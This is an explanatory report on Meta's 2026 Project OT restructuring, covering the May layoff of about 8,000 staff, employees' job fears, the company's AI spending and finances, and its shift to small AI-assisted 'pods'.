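# Meta's 2026 AI restructuring, its layoffs and employees' fear for their jobs

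## What Meta employees said in August 2026, and the layoffs behind it

Meta is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On 20 May 2026 it laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, and in the same week it moved another 7,000 into work on artificial intelligence (AI), according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026). Both were part of Project OT, an internal plan to reorganise the company around smaller teams and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and changing code, with little human direction. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has promised no further company-wide layoffs in 2026, but in August employees were still saying that they feared for their jobs.

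### The August statements

One anonymous employee said she had given up on having children while she worked at Meta because she feared being laid off. Without job security, family planning seemed "absurd" to her. Hindustan Times first reported her statement on 7 August in *'I gave up on having kids while I'm at Meta'* (2026), and International Business Times UK reported it later that day in *Meta Layoff Fears Push Employee to Delay Having Children* (2026).

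Her phrase "while I'm at Meta" ties the decision to her employer, so it doesn't quite amount to a decision never to have children. International Business Times UK described it both as delaying and as giving up. The decision means a short postponement for someone about to leave the company, but someone who means to stay ten years may never have children as a result.

Because she is anonymous, outsiders cannot confirm that she works at Meta, that her team lost people in May, or that she had firm plans for a child before then. Tech workers often post similar complaints on Blind, a forum that verifies where its users work but lets them post anonymously. Fortune (2025) drew on Blind posts after an earlier round of Meta dismissals. Blind's verification does not show whether a writer is sincere or whether many colleagues feel the same.

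Meta publishes its headcount and the size of its big layoffs, so the background to her statement can be checked. In covering the statement, International Business Times UK mistakenly put the latest round at 3,600 jobs, less than half the number Meta reported. The smaller figure appears to come from February 2025, when Meta dismissed people it had labelled low performers.

In mid-July, 26 employees whom Meta had picked for dismissal sued it, alleging that its AI-assisted selection fell disproportionately on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, counted among them eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who had taken parental leave. Meta answered that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. There had been similar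 complaints in 2025. One former employee, whom Fortune quoted from Blind, said they had exceeded expectations for several years, then "had a baby in 2024, got laid off". A disputed lawsuit and an anonymous post do not establish that Meta singles out new parents, but an employee thinking about a pregnancy that summer would have come across claims like these.

Gergely gives fuller statements from the same month in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers about the big technology companies. A long-serving engineer on Meta's AI infrastructure wrote out their full reasoning for him. The engineer had guessed that they had a 50% chance of being dismissed, and had started looking for other work a few weeks before 20 May.

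That guess was high. Outlook Business' *Meta may cut nearly 8,000 Facebook and Instagram jobs* gave roughly the right size for the cut before it happened, which was one person in ten. But Gergely (2026) reported in a later issue of *The Pulse* that some teams were cut by 30–40%. An engineer who did not know which teams those would be had reason to fear a larger cut than the average.

The engineer kept the job, collected offers from Google and several startups, and weighed them against staying. Meta offered better pay, familiar colleagues and systems of a size few other companies run. But morale was poor, reorganisation was constant, and there was little trust in the directors and vice-presidents who were meant to lead people through it. The engineer also expected Zuckerberg to order another round in 2027, and wrote that "no one is safe during a layoff". For a month, a supportive new manager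 tipped the balance towards staying. Then the founder of an AI startup came back with an offer of much more equity, and the engineer resigned.

Others told Gergely about similar bargaining. One engineer, whom Meta had moved to labelling data for AI training, was ready to take a pay cut to join Google. Meta made a counter-offer, Google outbid it, and the engineer left for higher pay. Another engineer wanted to start a company but agreed to stay until the end of the year because managers had hinted at a share grant that might exceed $1 million. Gergely spoke to seven high-ranking engineers who knew of such offers to people resigning. The grants he could confirm ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million, payable over three years.

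Senior engineers with offers from rivals are not representative of Meta's staff, and Gergely is open about thinking they should leave. Outlook Business described someone in a weaker position, a software engineer who had chosen Meta the year before over offers from Amazon, Robinhood and Capital One. Expecting a layoff in May, this engineer had applied for nearly 250 entry-level posts and had little response. A recent hire with no offers cannot respond to the fear of layoffs by securing a better contract, as a principal engineer can.

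### What job insecurity means

Researchers who study work call this job insecurity. It is quantitative when workers fear losing the job itself, and qualitative when they fear losing valued parts of it, such as pay, role or prospects.

Both terms describe perceived risk, which may be much higher or lower than the actual risk. The infrastructure engineer who guessed 50% and kept the job was insecure in this sense, while a colleague who suspected nothing before losing a job on the morning of 20 May was not insecure until then.

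Judging by the reason she gave, the woman who put off having children was afraid of losing her job. The engineer moved to data labelling still had a job, but wanted to leave because the work had changed. A change in work can also make employees fear for their jobs. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, described reassigned employees who complained of "mind-numbing" tasks and thought that some of those tasks would help to automate their own jobs.

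### Headcount, and the cuts since 2022

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports revenue of $64.60 billion for July to September 2026, including $63.06 billion from advertising. On an average day that September, 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps.

The workforce behind those apps is small by comparison. Meta reported 78,865 employees for 31 December 2025. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 for 30 June 2026, six weeks after the layoff. The June total still includes the roughly 8,000 people laid off in May, most of whom were due to drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, about 67,500 remain, some 14% fewer than at the start of the year. The fall of about 3,400 between the two totals came on top of the May layoff, presumably through a mixture of resignations, unfilled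 posts and smaller cuts.

Meta also booked $1.18 billion in severance costs for the May round. That averages nearly $150,000 for each of the 8,000 people laid off, though the amount any one person received could have been very different.

None of this was new to people who had been at the company for a few years. Meta grew very fast during the pandemic. Fortune (2022) put its staff at just under 72,000 at the end of 2021 and more than 87,000 by the following September. That November Meta cut 11,000 jobs, leaving about 76,000. Fortune (2023) reported a further 10,000 cuts in March 2023, when Zuckerberg was speaking of "efficiency". Together, the two rounds were equivalent to 24% of the peak workforce.

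Meta then started hiring again. Gergely says that headcount was back at 2022 levels by 2025, and asks what the layoffs had been for. He is right if the comparison is with the level just after the first cut, but at the end of 2025 headcount was still more than 8,000 below its peak. His question is still reasonable, because employees who were there in those years saw the company lay off a quarter of its staff and then recruit thousands more.

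Meta then made two smaller cuts in 2025, dismissing its supposed low performers in February and cutting roughly 600 roles in its AI division in October, according to Condia's *Meta's $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead*. By 2026 the total since November 2022 had passed 30,000, according to NDTV's *She Survived Meta Layoffs. Her Entire Team Didn't*. The larger rounds, listed in the table, add up to about 33,000, which is consistent with that total.

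| Date | Jobs cut | Where | Stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 11,000 | Whole company | Zuckerberg said that he had hired too many people | Fortune, NDTV |
| March 2023 | 10,000 | Whole company | "Efficiency" | Fortune |
| February 2025 | Probably about 3,600 | People whom Meta rated as low performers | Poor performance | Fortune |
| October 2025 | About 600 | AI division | Restructuring | Condia |
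| May 2026 | About 8,000 | Whole company | Teams should not be "bigger than needed" | Meta, Outlook Business |
| November 2026 | None | Second wave of Project OT | Zuckerberg called off the planning on 19 May | The Next Web |

Meta's stated reasons for the layoffs changed considerably over those four years. In 2022 Zuckerberg blamed himself, telling staff in a message quoted by NDTV, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." In February 2025 the company blamed the people it was dismissing. Some of them objected, and one told Fortune the label felt like a "scarlet letter". By 2026 the stated problem was the size of its teams.

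That last reason is probably the hardest for the remaining staff to live with. Someone who fears a cut of low performers can try to get good reviews, but a good review helps less when the company has decided that a team of fifteen should be a team of five. Gergely similarly writes that people have no control over whether their position ends up on a list.

### A fifth of the workforce in one week

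In May 2026, Meta laid off 8,000 employees and transferred another 7,000 to different jobs. Together, these 15,000 people made up about one in five Meta employees. They were 19% of its staff at the end of 2025, or 20% of its June headcount, which still included the employees being laid off.

The transfers alone affected about one in ten of the remaining staff. But Gergely estimates, based on conversations with people at the company, that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs. Meta has not published comparable figures.

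The transfers gave remaining staff a second thing to fear, although nobody who moved became unemployed. Someone who kept their job in the layoff could still learn the following Monday that somebody higher up had assigned them to another kind of work. Gergely reports that neither managers nor the people transferred had any say in the moves.

AI agents also set this round apart from earlier ones. Unlike a chatbot, which gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent carries on by itself. To fix a bug, for example, it reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. In theory, then, an agent can do part of a person's work, while older software only sped that work up. A company that believes this has a reason to want fewer people even when business is good, and the reason gets stronger as agents improve. Gergely imagines employees who have job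 security "only until the next model release".

Meta's leaders did believe something like it at the start of the year. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, cites an internal document in which a human-resources executive expected job losses at least as large as those of 2022 and 2023. Reuters published the investigation on 26 August, almost three weeks after the woman who had given up on having children spoke, so the public did not yet know how much larger the planned cuts had been when she did.

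Zuckerberg's promise rules out another company-wide layoff in 2026. As The Next Web pointed out, it leaves Meta free to cut single teams at any time, and it does not extend to 2027. The infrastructure engineer who left for a startup had been worried about a layoff in early 2027.

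## Why Meta cut jobs while its AI spending rose

How likely Meta is to lay people off again depends on why it did so in May 2026. Its revenue grew by more than a quarter that year, and it made a profit in each of the first three quarters. But its capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as AI chips and data centres, was growing much faster than revenue, and by the summer it was using up nearly all the cash the business brought in.

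### Meta's finances in 2026

The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after capital spending. The April to June column comes from Meta's results and the July to September column from Xinhua. The January to March column is Meta's half-year totals minus the April to June figures.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
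|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating income | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Net income | 26.8 | 15.8 | 9.9 |
| Capital spending | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

A legal settlement and an earlier tax benefit make the drop in Meta's profit look worse than it was. In August Meta settled with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and recorded a $9.89 billion charge. Without that charge, operating income for July to September would have been about $22.9 billion, up from $20.5 billion a year earlier. A tax benefit of about $5 billion had also raised net income in the first quarter. The second quarter included $1.18 billion in severance for the May layoff, less than half of that quarter's legal charges.

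The drop in free cash flow came mostly from capital spending. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that Meta had raised its capital spending forecast for the year to $125–145 billion. Meta lifted the low end to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about $49 billion more in the last three months of the year to reach even the low end. Analysts expected about $140 billion for the full year, almost double the 2025 figure, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

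Meta funded its AI spending in several ways. It borrowed $24.9 billion between April and June. It bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Gerut reports that Meta is also moving investment out of Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business. Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for acquisitions and employees' compensation.

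### Three meanings of an "AI-driven" layoff

People who call a layoff AI-driven can mean quite different things:

- **Automation:** AI now does the work that the dismissed employees used to do.
- **Funding:** the company is saving on payroll to help pay for AI.
- **Pretext:** managers wanted the cut anyway, perhaps because they had hired too many people, and AI is the reason they gave.

These three explanations can all be partly true of the same layoff, but they imply different risks for the employees who remain. If AI is replacing staff, their risk of losing their jobs grows as the models improve. If Meta is cutting payroll to help pay for AI, the risk grows with its spending on chips. If AI is a pretext, the risk hardly depends on progress in AI and rises whenever managers think the company has too many employees.

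### Automation, present or expected

Meta's leaders made the case for automation. According to The Slop, a news website, Zuckerberg wrote in January that "a single very talented person" was starting to finish projects that once needed big teams. Entrepreneur's *Meta Cut 8,000 Jobs* quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, making a stronger claim: "Our agents primarily do the work", with employees there to direct and review them.

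Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, written a few weeks before the layoff, presents the same phrase as part of a future that Bosworth was describing in a memo, although the phrase sounds like a description of how Meta already worked. A company can dismiss people and carry on as before if its agents already do most of the work, but if it only expects them to, it has to hope that they are ready before it needs the staff it dismissed.

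Meta mostly told its staff what it expected the new structure to achieve. Two days before the layoff, its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo obtained for Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) that the structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams". She added, "We believe this will make us more productive". In March, people familiar with the plans had given Reuters a similar account. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) reported, based on that account, that the layoffs would "lay the groundwork" for AI agents to take over more business processes.

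Cutting staff in advance can make sense if agents will take over much of the work within a year, because the company saves a year of pay and settles its new teams sooner, but if they won't, it has dismissed people it still needs. By July Zuckerberg had conceded that the agents had not improved as fast as he expected, so at least some of the May cut rested on a forecast that had not yet come true. He has not given up on the forecast. In a later essay quoted by The Next Web, he predicts plenty of jobs overall but allows that "company sizes may shrink".

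### Saving on payroll to pay for AI

Reuters' sources said in March that the cuts were also meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure. Entrepreneur gives this as the purpose of the May layoff. Meta came close to saying so itself when it told Reuters that Project OT included cost-cutting, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The timing also fits, since analysts expected the year's AI infrastructure spending to use up all the cash from Meta's operations.

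The sums are less convincing. Meta does not publish what the people it dismissed had been costing it, so suppose that each cost $400,000 a year in salary, shares, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes. The saving is then:

8,000 × $400,000 = $3.2 billion a year

That is 2.4% of $135 billion, the low end of Meta's latest forecast for capital spending. Cutting 8,000 jobs would cover the full $135 billion in one year only if each job had cost Meta nearly $17 million a year.

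A rough check against Meta's results suggests that its average employee costs more than the $400,000 in the example. Between April and June the company recorded $7.66 billion of pay in shares, or about $101,000 per employee. At that rate, shares alone come to about $400,000 a year, before any salary. But a small number of AI researchers with very large pay packages raise the average, and most of the people who lost their jobs probably cost less than that.

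The layoff saves little compared with Meta's capital spending, even across a wide range of estimates of the cost per employee. At $250,000 per employee, it saves $2 billion a year, or 1.5% of the capital spending. At $600,000, it saves $4.8 billion, or 3.6%. Entrepreneur reports that Meta also cancelled 6,000 open positions. If Meta saves $400,000 a year for each laid-off employee and each cancelled position, the total is $5.6 billion, or 4.1%.

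A one-year comparison, however, somewhat understates the savings from the layoff, because Meta pays for a chip once but would have paid the dismissed employees every year. Over six years, the 8,000 dismissals save $19.2 billion, or 14% of what Meta will spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Meta will probably buy more chips in 2027 and after.

Cutting a dollar of salary raises Meta's profit that same year, while spending a dollar on a data centre lowers profit gradually. Accountants spread the data centre's cost over the years Meta expects to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If Meta spread $135 billion evenly over six years, the charge would be $22.5 billion a year, and the payroll saving would offset 14% of it. Six years is an assumption, and the true period varies by asset because buildings last much longer than chips.

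The layoff looks more useful when its savings are compared with Meta's depreciation so far. Depreciation came to $6.36 billion in April to June, about $2 billion more than a year earlier. The payroll saving is $0.8 billion a quarter, enough to cover 40% of that increase. That would matter to an executive who wanted to protect the next few quarters' profits. It will matter less as depreciation on the new data centres rises. The book value of Meta's property and equipment rose from $176 billion to $226 billion in six months, and Meta still has nearly all of that to depreciate.

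In cash, the layoff probably did nothing for Meta in 2026. Most of the 8,000 were due to leave the headcount by the end of September. Three months without their pay saves about $0.8 billion, less than the severance cost. Some of the saving isn't in cash anyway, because Meta pays many employees partly in shares, and it can't buy chips with shares that it decides not to give them. (It does save the cash it would have paid in tax when those shares vested.)

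The job cuts provided only a small part of the money for the data centres. From April to June, Meta borrowed nearly eight times what the cuts save in a year, and the teen mental health settlement cost three years' worth of those savings.

### Pay for top AI engineers

The savings could cover a smaller expense. TechSpot reports that people familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta meant to spend some of the money on large pay packages for top AI engineers. *Meta cuts 600 AI roles* (Buntz, 2025) describes earlier reports that Meta had offered researchers at rival companies more than $100 million. A year's savings from 8,000 layoffs would pay for 32 packages of $100 million.

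In October 2025, Meta told investors that infrastructure would be the largest cause of rising costs in 2026 and that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second largest, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

The 2026 results confirm the warning. Pay in shares was 58% higher in April to June than a year earlier, although headcount was down by 1%. The increase of $2.8 billion in one quarter is nearly as much as the layoff saves in a year on the $400,000 assumption. Meta does not say how much of it went to AI engineers, and employees outside AI also receive shares. Still, with share pay growing this fast, Meta is paying more for some employees while dismissing a tenth of its staff, rather than really economising on people.

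The layoff did not lower Meta's forecast for its total expenses either. When Meta reported its 2025 results, it predicted expenses of $162–169 billion for 2026. In July, after the layoff, it predicted $165–169 billion, having raised the low end to account for legal charges. Either Meta had allowed for the layoff from the start or it had found other uses for the savings.

Meta had done something similar in February 2025, when it dismissed employees it considered low performers while speeding up its hiring of machine-learning engineers (Fortune, 2025). The company was replacing some employees with others it wanted more, and AI agents had little to do with it.

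### Investors' doubts

Shareholders had reasons to want Meta to limit its spending. Its stock fell in October 2025 when the company warned of much higher costs. Politis writes that by May 2026 some investors were questioning the returns on its AI spending. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta's quarterly free cash flow had fallen by 91%. It also quoted an analyst who thought Meta might struggle to build credibility in a field where it was "already a laggard".

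The layoffs save an amount equal to only 2% of the capital budget, too little to do much to ease these doubts. Meta may have intended the cuts partly as a signal that it was controlling some of its costs, but this is a guess, as no one at the company has said so.

Investors reacted better in October. Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" in the third-quarter results that Meta (2026) published, and the shares rose by more than 5% after hours. Gerut attributes the rise to revenue growth and to interest in Meta's new AI tools. She also cites Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, who found that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for them. If they lose patience, Meta can slow its building or cut other costs, including staff.

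### AI as an excuse

Sceptics say companies in general like to blame AI for layoffs because it makes them look modern. Kara Dennison, a careers adviser quoted by daily.dev (2026), argues that blaming AI "signals innovation", whereas admitting to financial strain worries investors and customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that a plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if the company can't name the work it is redesigning.

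Meta's history gives sceptics some reason to doubt its explanation. Its stated reasons have changed from one round of cuts to the next, and dismissed employees have disputed them. *Meta's 'low performer' layoffs disputed by fired staffers and criticized by experts* (Nolan, 2025) reported that experts also questioned how Meta had picked its "lowest performers". Headcount then grew by 6% over 2025, so by January 2026 the company had thousands of recent hires it might have regretted.

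The idea that AI was just an excuse explains little of the 2026 layoff, mainly because Meta also moved 7,000 people into AI work, which a company looking only for an excuse would not have needed to do. Overhiring is also a weak explanation, because the workforce was still smaller than in 2022. Revenue per employee in April to June was about 29% higher than a year earlier, even with the 8,000 laid-off employees still in the headcount. Meta also had little financial strain to hide, since its quarterly results disclosed its cash flow.

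Ordinary cost-cutting was probably part of the reason. Project OT also included closing open positions and removing people Meta rated as poor performers, and companies did both long before AI agents existed. But Meta seems to have cut jobs mainly because it believed agents would soon allow smaller teams and because it wanted to spend its payroll differently.

### How many layoffs companies blame on AI

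Outside Meta, the best-known count of job cuts blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It tallies the cuts US employers announce by the reason they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The figure for all of 2025 was 54,836. Goldman Sachs keeps its own count, which reached 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

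Both counts depend on what employers choose to say. Challenger does not independently check what caused each cut, according to Human Resources Director. The national figures therefore also mix cuts made because AI replaced workers, cuts made to pay for AI, and cuts for which AI was a pretext. A company that replaced its call centre with software is counted in the same way as one that wanted money for chips.

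Meta's layoffs show why it is difficult to count the jobs lost to AI. Its 8,000 dismissals are equivalent to more than 5% of the cuts that Challenger attributes to AI in 2026. Whether they belong in that total depends on which of Meta's stated reasons one accepts, because the company has cited smaller teams, productivity and cost-cutting as well as AI. Meta also cancelled 6,000 vacancies, which a count of layoffs would exclude, although AI may have had just as much to do with them.

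The monthly figures fluctuate too much to track what AI can do. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times as many as in October, but AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month. Some of the November announcements also concern cuts planned for years ahead. Blumenfeld (2026) mentions in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, a plan that could change a great deal before then.

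Excluding November, Challenger's count since 2023 is about 193,000, roughly 15,000 lower than Goldman's for roughly the same period.

AI's effect on jobs looks smaller so far in broader labour statistics. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she does not see AI replacing workers en masse. Goldman's analysts see damage, but only in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Wilkins adds that unemployment among early-career tech workers is above the industry average.

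Technology is also the sector where employers are cutting the most jobs. Announced cuts across the US economy were 41% lower in January to November than a year before, but Blumenfeld reports that those in technology rose by 16%, to 178,450. AI spending creates jobs elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, though few of those jobs would suit a software engineer laid off by Meta.

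## The plan to run Meta with smaller teams and AI agents

Project OT was Meta's attempt to act on what its leaders expected of AI agents. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. She worked from scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviewed more than 20 people with knowledge of the company, according to The Next Web. Most of the people who described the plan to her are anonymous. Meta confirmed to Reuters that the plan existed, but said it had never assumed it would carry out every part.

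### Asian startups and a pilot with five pods

Meta was trying out small teams months before Project OT. In 2025 its chief data officer, Alex Schultz, and head of product, Naomi Gleit, visited Asia and admired startups there that had built their organisation charts around AI, according to a Reuters passage that Gergely quotes, which cites three people familiar with the trips. Gleit gave Reuters a slightly different account in June 2026. She said she had spent a lot of time in Meta's Singapore office, that practices there had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas came from the bottom up.

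Meta also commissioned research into how AI startups organise themselves, and it set up pilots. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, announced an early pilot with 15 to 20 people in five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. Meta's product teams usually planned six months ahead, but each pod was to build a prototype in a four-week sprint. At that pace, the five pods could try about 30 ideas in half a year.

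Archibong compared this to the fast break in basketball, when a team attacks before the other side can set up its defence. It "lets you take more shots – and better ones", he wrote in a post quoted by Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. He expected AI tools to let Meta explore more ideas at less cost.

A pilot like this can show whether four people with AI tools build prototypes quickly, but not whether they could keep a product running for billions of users, as many of Meta's larger teams do.

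By October 2025 an internal post called the "AI-Native Playbook" was urging other teams to adopt the model. An "AI-native" team is organised around AI from the start instead of having AI tools added later. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, made a related case for small teams that month, when he cut jobs in the AI division. He wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025) that with fewer people, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing".

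Arithmetic supports Wang. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 105 pairs for a team of 15 and 6 for a team of four. But pods that depend on each other's work also have to talk, and ten pods make 45 pairs. The gain is largest when each pod can finish its work alone, as a pod building a prototype usually can.

### The January retreat

In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives came up with Project OT at their annual leadership retreat, held at his compound in Hawaii. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would oversee it. Reuters based this on one planning document and three people familiar with the project. Arise News quoted another line from the documents, "workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first".

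The playbook had already proposed smaller teams with fewer managers as a model other teams could adopt. At the retreat, the idea became a plan for the company, and executives soon added dates and job cuts.

Neither the documents nor Meta's public statements fully explain the hurry. Gergely points out that Meta faced no outside pressure to change so fast. He suspects Zuckerberg fears that a nimbler startup could do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Myspace was the leading social network in early 2008, but three years later it had lost more than 40 million monthly visitors. It had about 800 employees, twice as many as Facebook at the time.

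If Zuckerberg had Myspace in mind, its history complicates Archibong's argument. Chris DeWolfe, a Myspace co-founder, later said, "We tried to create every feature in the world", and thought the company should have concentrated on five to ten. Trying more things was part of what went wrong. Meta could still avoid that mistake by building many prototypes and launching few.

Gergely also doubts that Meta could copy the startups. He agrees that engineering teams at startups are getting much smaller, but those companies stayed small by hiring slowly and never had to lay off large numbers of people. Meta had about 79,000 employees in January and planned to move to smaller teams within a year.

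The pods spread quickly. Early in 2026 Meta began reorganising about 1,000 people who worked on developer tools in Reality Labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*, which cites a memo obtained by Business Insider. That was at least fifty times the number in Archibong's five pods. By June at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted some version of the pod structure.

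### Builders, pod leads and unit heads

Under the playbook, a product team of 10 to 20 specialists would become a pod of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and a builder might do any of the three jobs. In the Reality Labs pilot, for example, engineers could take on design tasks. Meta would remove layers of middle management, and "agent-assisted analysis" would help set daily priorities, which had been part of a manager's job.

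Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, an arrangement that one internal announcement called a "village approach". Human-resources staff and "AI systems" would support the unit heads. Meta declined to tell Reuters what those systems were, but said that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions.

A pod lead ran each pod day to day but had no formal authority as a manager. This confused some of the people chosen for the job. One wrote internally that they would get no manager training and added, "I'm not getting access to ratings & manager tools", according to TechSpot. Meta said teams had tested different ways of becoming more agile.

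Because the two roles are separate, the pod lead can't rate the work of everyone else in the pod, despite seeing it every day. The unit head rates it, but has dozens of other people to follow. Spending half an hour a week with each of 40 people would take a unit head 20 hours, half a normal working week. Employees who fear a layoff may reasonably worry that the person judging them barely knows what they do.

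Meta has since moved back towards managers in at least one division. After spending a year telling managers to write code, by September it was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*).

### What happens to a unit of 40 people

Much depends on what Meta does with the people left over. In a hypothetical unit, one head oversees four specialist teams of ten, each with a manager, six engineers, a designer, a product manager and a data analyst.

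Meta could keep all 40 people in this unit and divide them into ten pods of four. Or it could replace each team of ten with a single pod of three engineers and a designer, like Archibong's, and expect that pod to do the whole team's work with the help of agents.

| | Four specialist teams | Ten pods, everyone stays | One pod per old team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| People per team | 10 | 4 | 4 |
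| Engineers per team | 6 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Managers below the unit head | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| People who report directly to the unit head | 4 | 40 | 16 |

With ten pods, nobody has to leave, but the four managers lose their role. The four designers can cover only four pods, so in the other six an engineer or someone else has to do the design work. These people face qualitative job insecurity, since they may lose the work they trained for.

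With one pod per old team, 24 of the 40 people, or 60%, are surplus, which happens to match the most drastic scenario that Meta's executives explored. The playbook's ranges allow for reductions from 50%, when a team of ten becomes a pod of five, to 85%, when a team of 20 becomes a pod of three. Gergely reads an internal presentation that Reuters obtained as describing one pod per old team, with three to five people doing what 10 to 20 had done before.

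The cuts would then reach the unit heads too. Sixteen people are too few for a head who is meant to oversee 30 to 50, so Meta could merge three such units into one of 48. The merged unit would need one head in place of the three heads and 12 team managers in the original units.

Gergely lists practical problems with teams this small. Engineers at companies like Meta take turns being on call, which means answering alerts when a system fails, often at night. He thinks a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. Each old team in the example has six, so an engineer is on call one week in six, compared with one week in three in a pod with three engineers. Two pods could share a rota, but then each engineer would answer alerts about systems that two separate teams used to run.

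Absences are also harder to cover in small teams. If one member of a five-person pod is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, two people are left to do all the work. People who leave take their knowledge of the systems with them, and those who stay have less time to experiment and fewer colleagues to learn from.

He concedes that a tiny team can work well if its members are very senior, have sound judgment and know their field thoroughly. Few teams at a large company consist only of such people, so the company must decide who they are to form "talent-dense" pods.

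### "Irreplaceable Talent"

Meta's human-resources department created a tool to identify what it called "Irreplaceable Talent". According to TechSpot, the tool's categories included a hypothetical "10X Performer". The name comes from an old software-industry idea that the best programmers are ten times as productive as ordinary ones. How the tool rated people, and how many it identified, is not public.

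A company shrinking its teams has a reason to want such a list. A pod of four loses a quarter of its people when one leaves, compared with a fifteenth for a team of 15. Rivals are most likely to hire the people most worth keeping, and a large layoff gives those people a reason to consider offers.

If the tool was meant to prevent resignations, it didn't prevent all of them. In the summer, Meta was still offering large share grants to senior engineers who had already said they were leaving. The company may have failed to identify them in time, or identified them and done nothing until they resigned.

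The label can also frighten employees who don't receive it. If they learn that the company keeps a list of irreplaceable colleagues, they may conclude that it considers them replaceable.

### Two waves, and cuts of up to 60% in some teams

Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November 2026. Some employees would move to new units, others would lose their jobs, and Meta would close open positions. The evidence for the main parts of the plan varies:

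| Part of the plan | What Reuters based it on | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the daily work, overseen by smaller teams | One planning document and three people | Confirmed that Project OT existed |
| Some teams shrink by up to 60% | Two people | Confirmed, as scenarios for certain teams |
| Job losses at least as large as the roughly 25% of 2022–2023 | A human-resources executive's projection in one document | Gave no total in its statement |
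| Waves in May and November | Planning documents | Confirmed |
| Zuckerberg stops planning for November | One document | Declined to make him available for comment |

Reuters' sources said executives explored reducing many teams by as much as 60%. That is smaller than a 60% cut to Meta's whole workforce, which would have affected about 47,000 people. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) overstates this in its headline, which translates as "Zuckerberg wanted to cut 60% of Meta's employees and replace them with AI", but the article correctly reports Meta's denial that it planned any such thing.

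Even a team that did shrink by 60% could dismiss a much smaller share of its employees. Suppose that four of the 40 posts in the example were vacant, and that Meta closed those four, moved ten people to AI work and dismissed ten. The team would lose 24 posts, but ten of its 36 employees, or 28%, would lose their jobs.

The number of people who would have lost their jobs under the plan is much less certain. A quarter of Meta's workforce at the start of 2026 was about 19,700 people. If the human-resources executive's projection covered both waves, and May accounted for 8,000, at least another 11,700 people would have been laid off in November. But The Next Web reports that leaders called off the November wave before working out how many people would go. Gergely suspects, without citing a document, that Meta was planning to lay off 30–40% of the company, or roughly 24,000 to 32,000 people.

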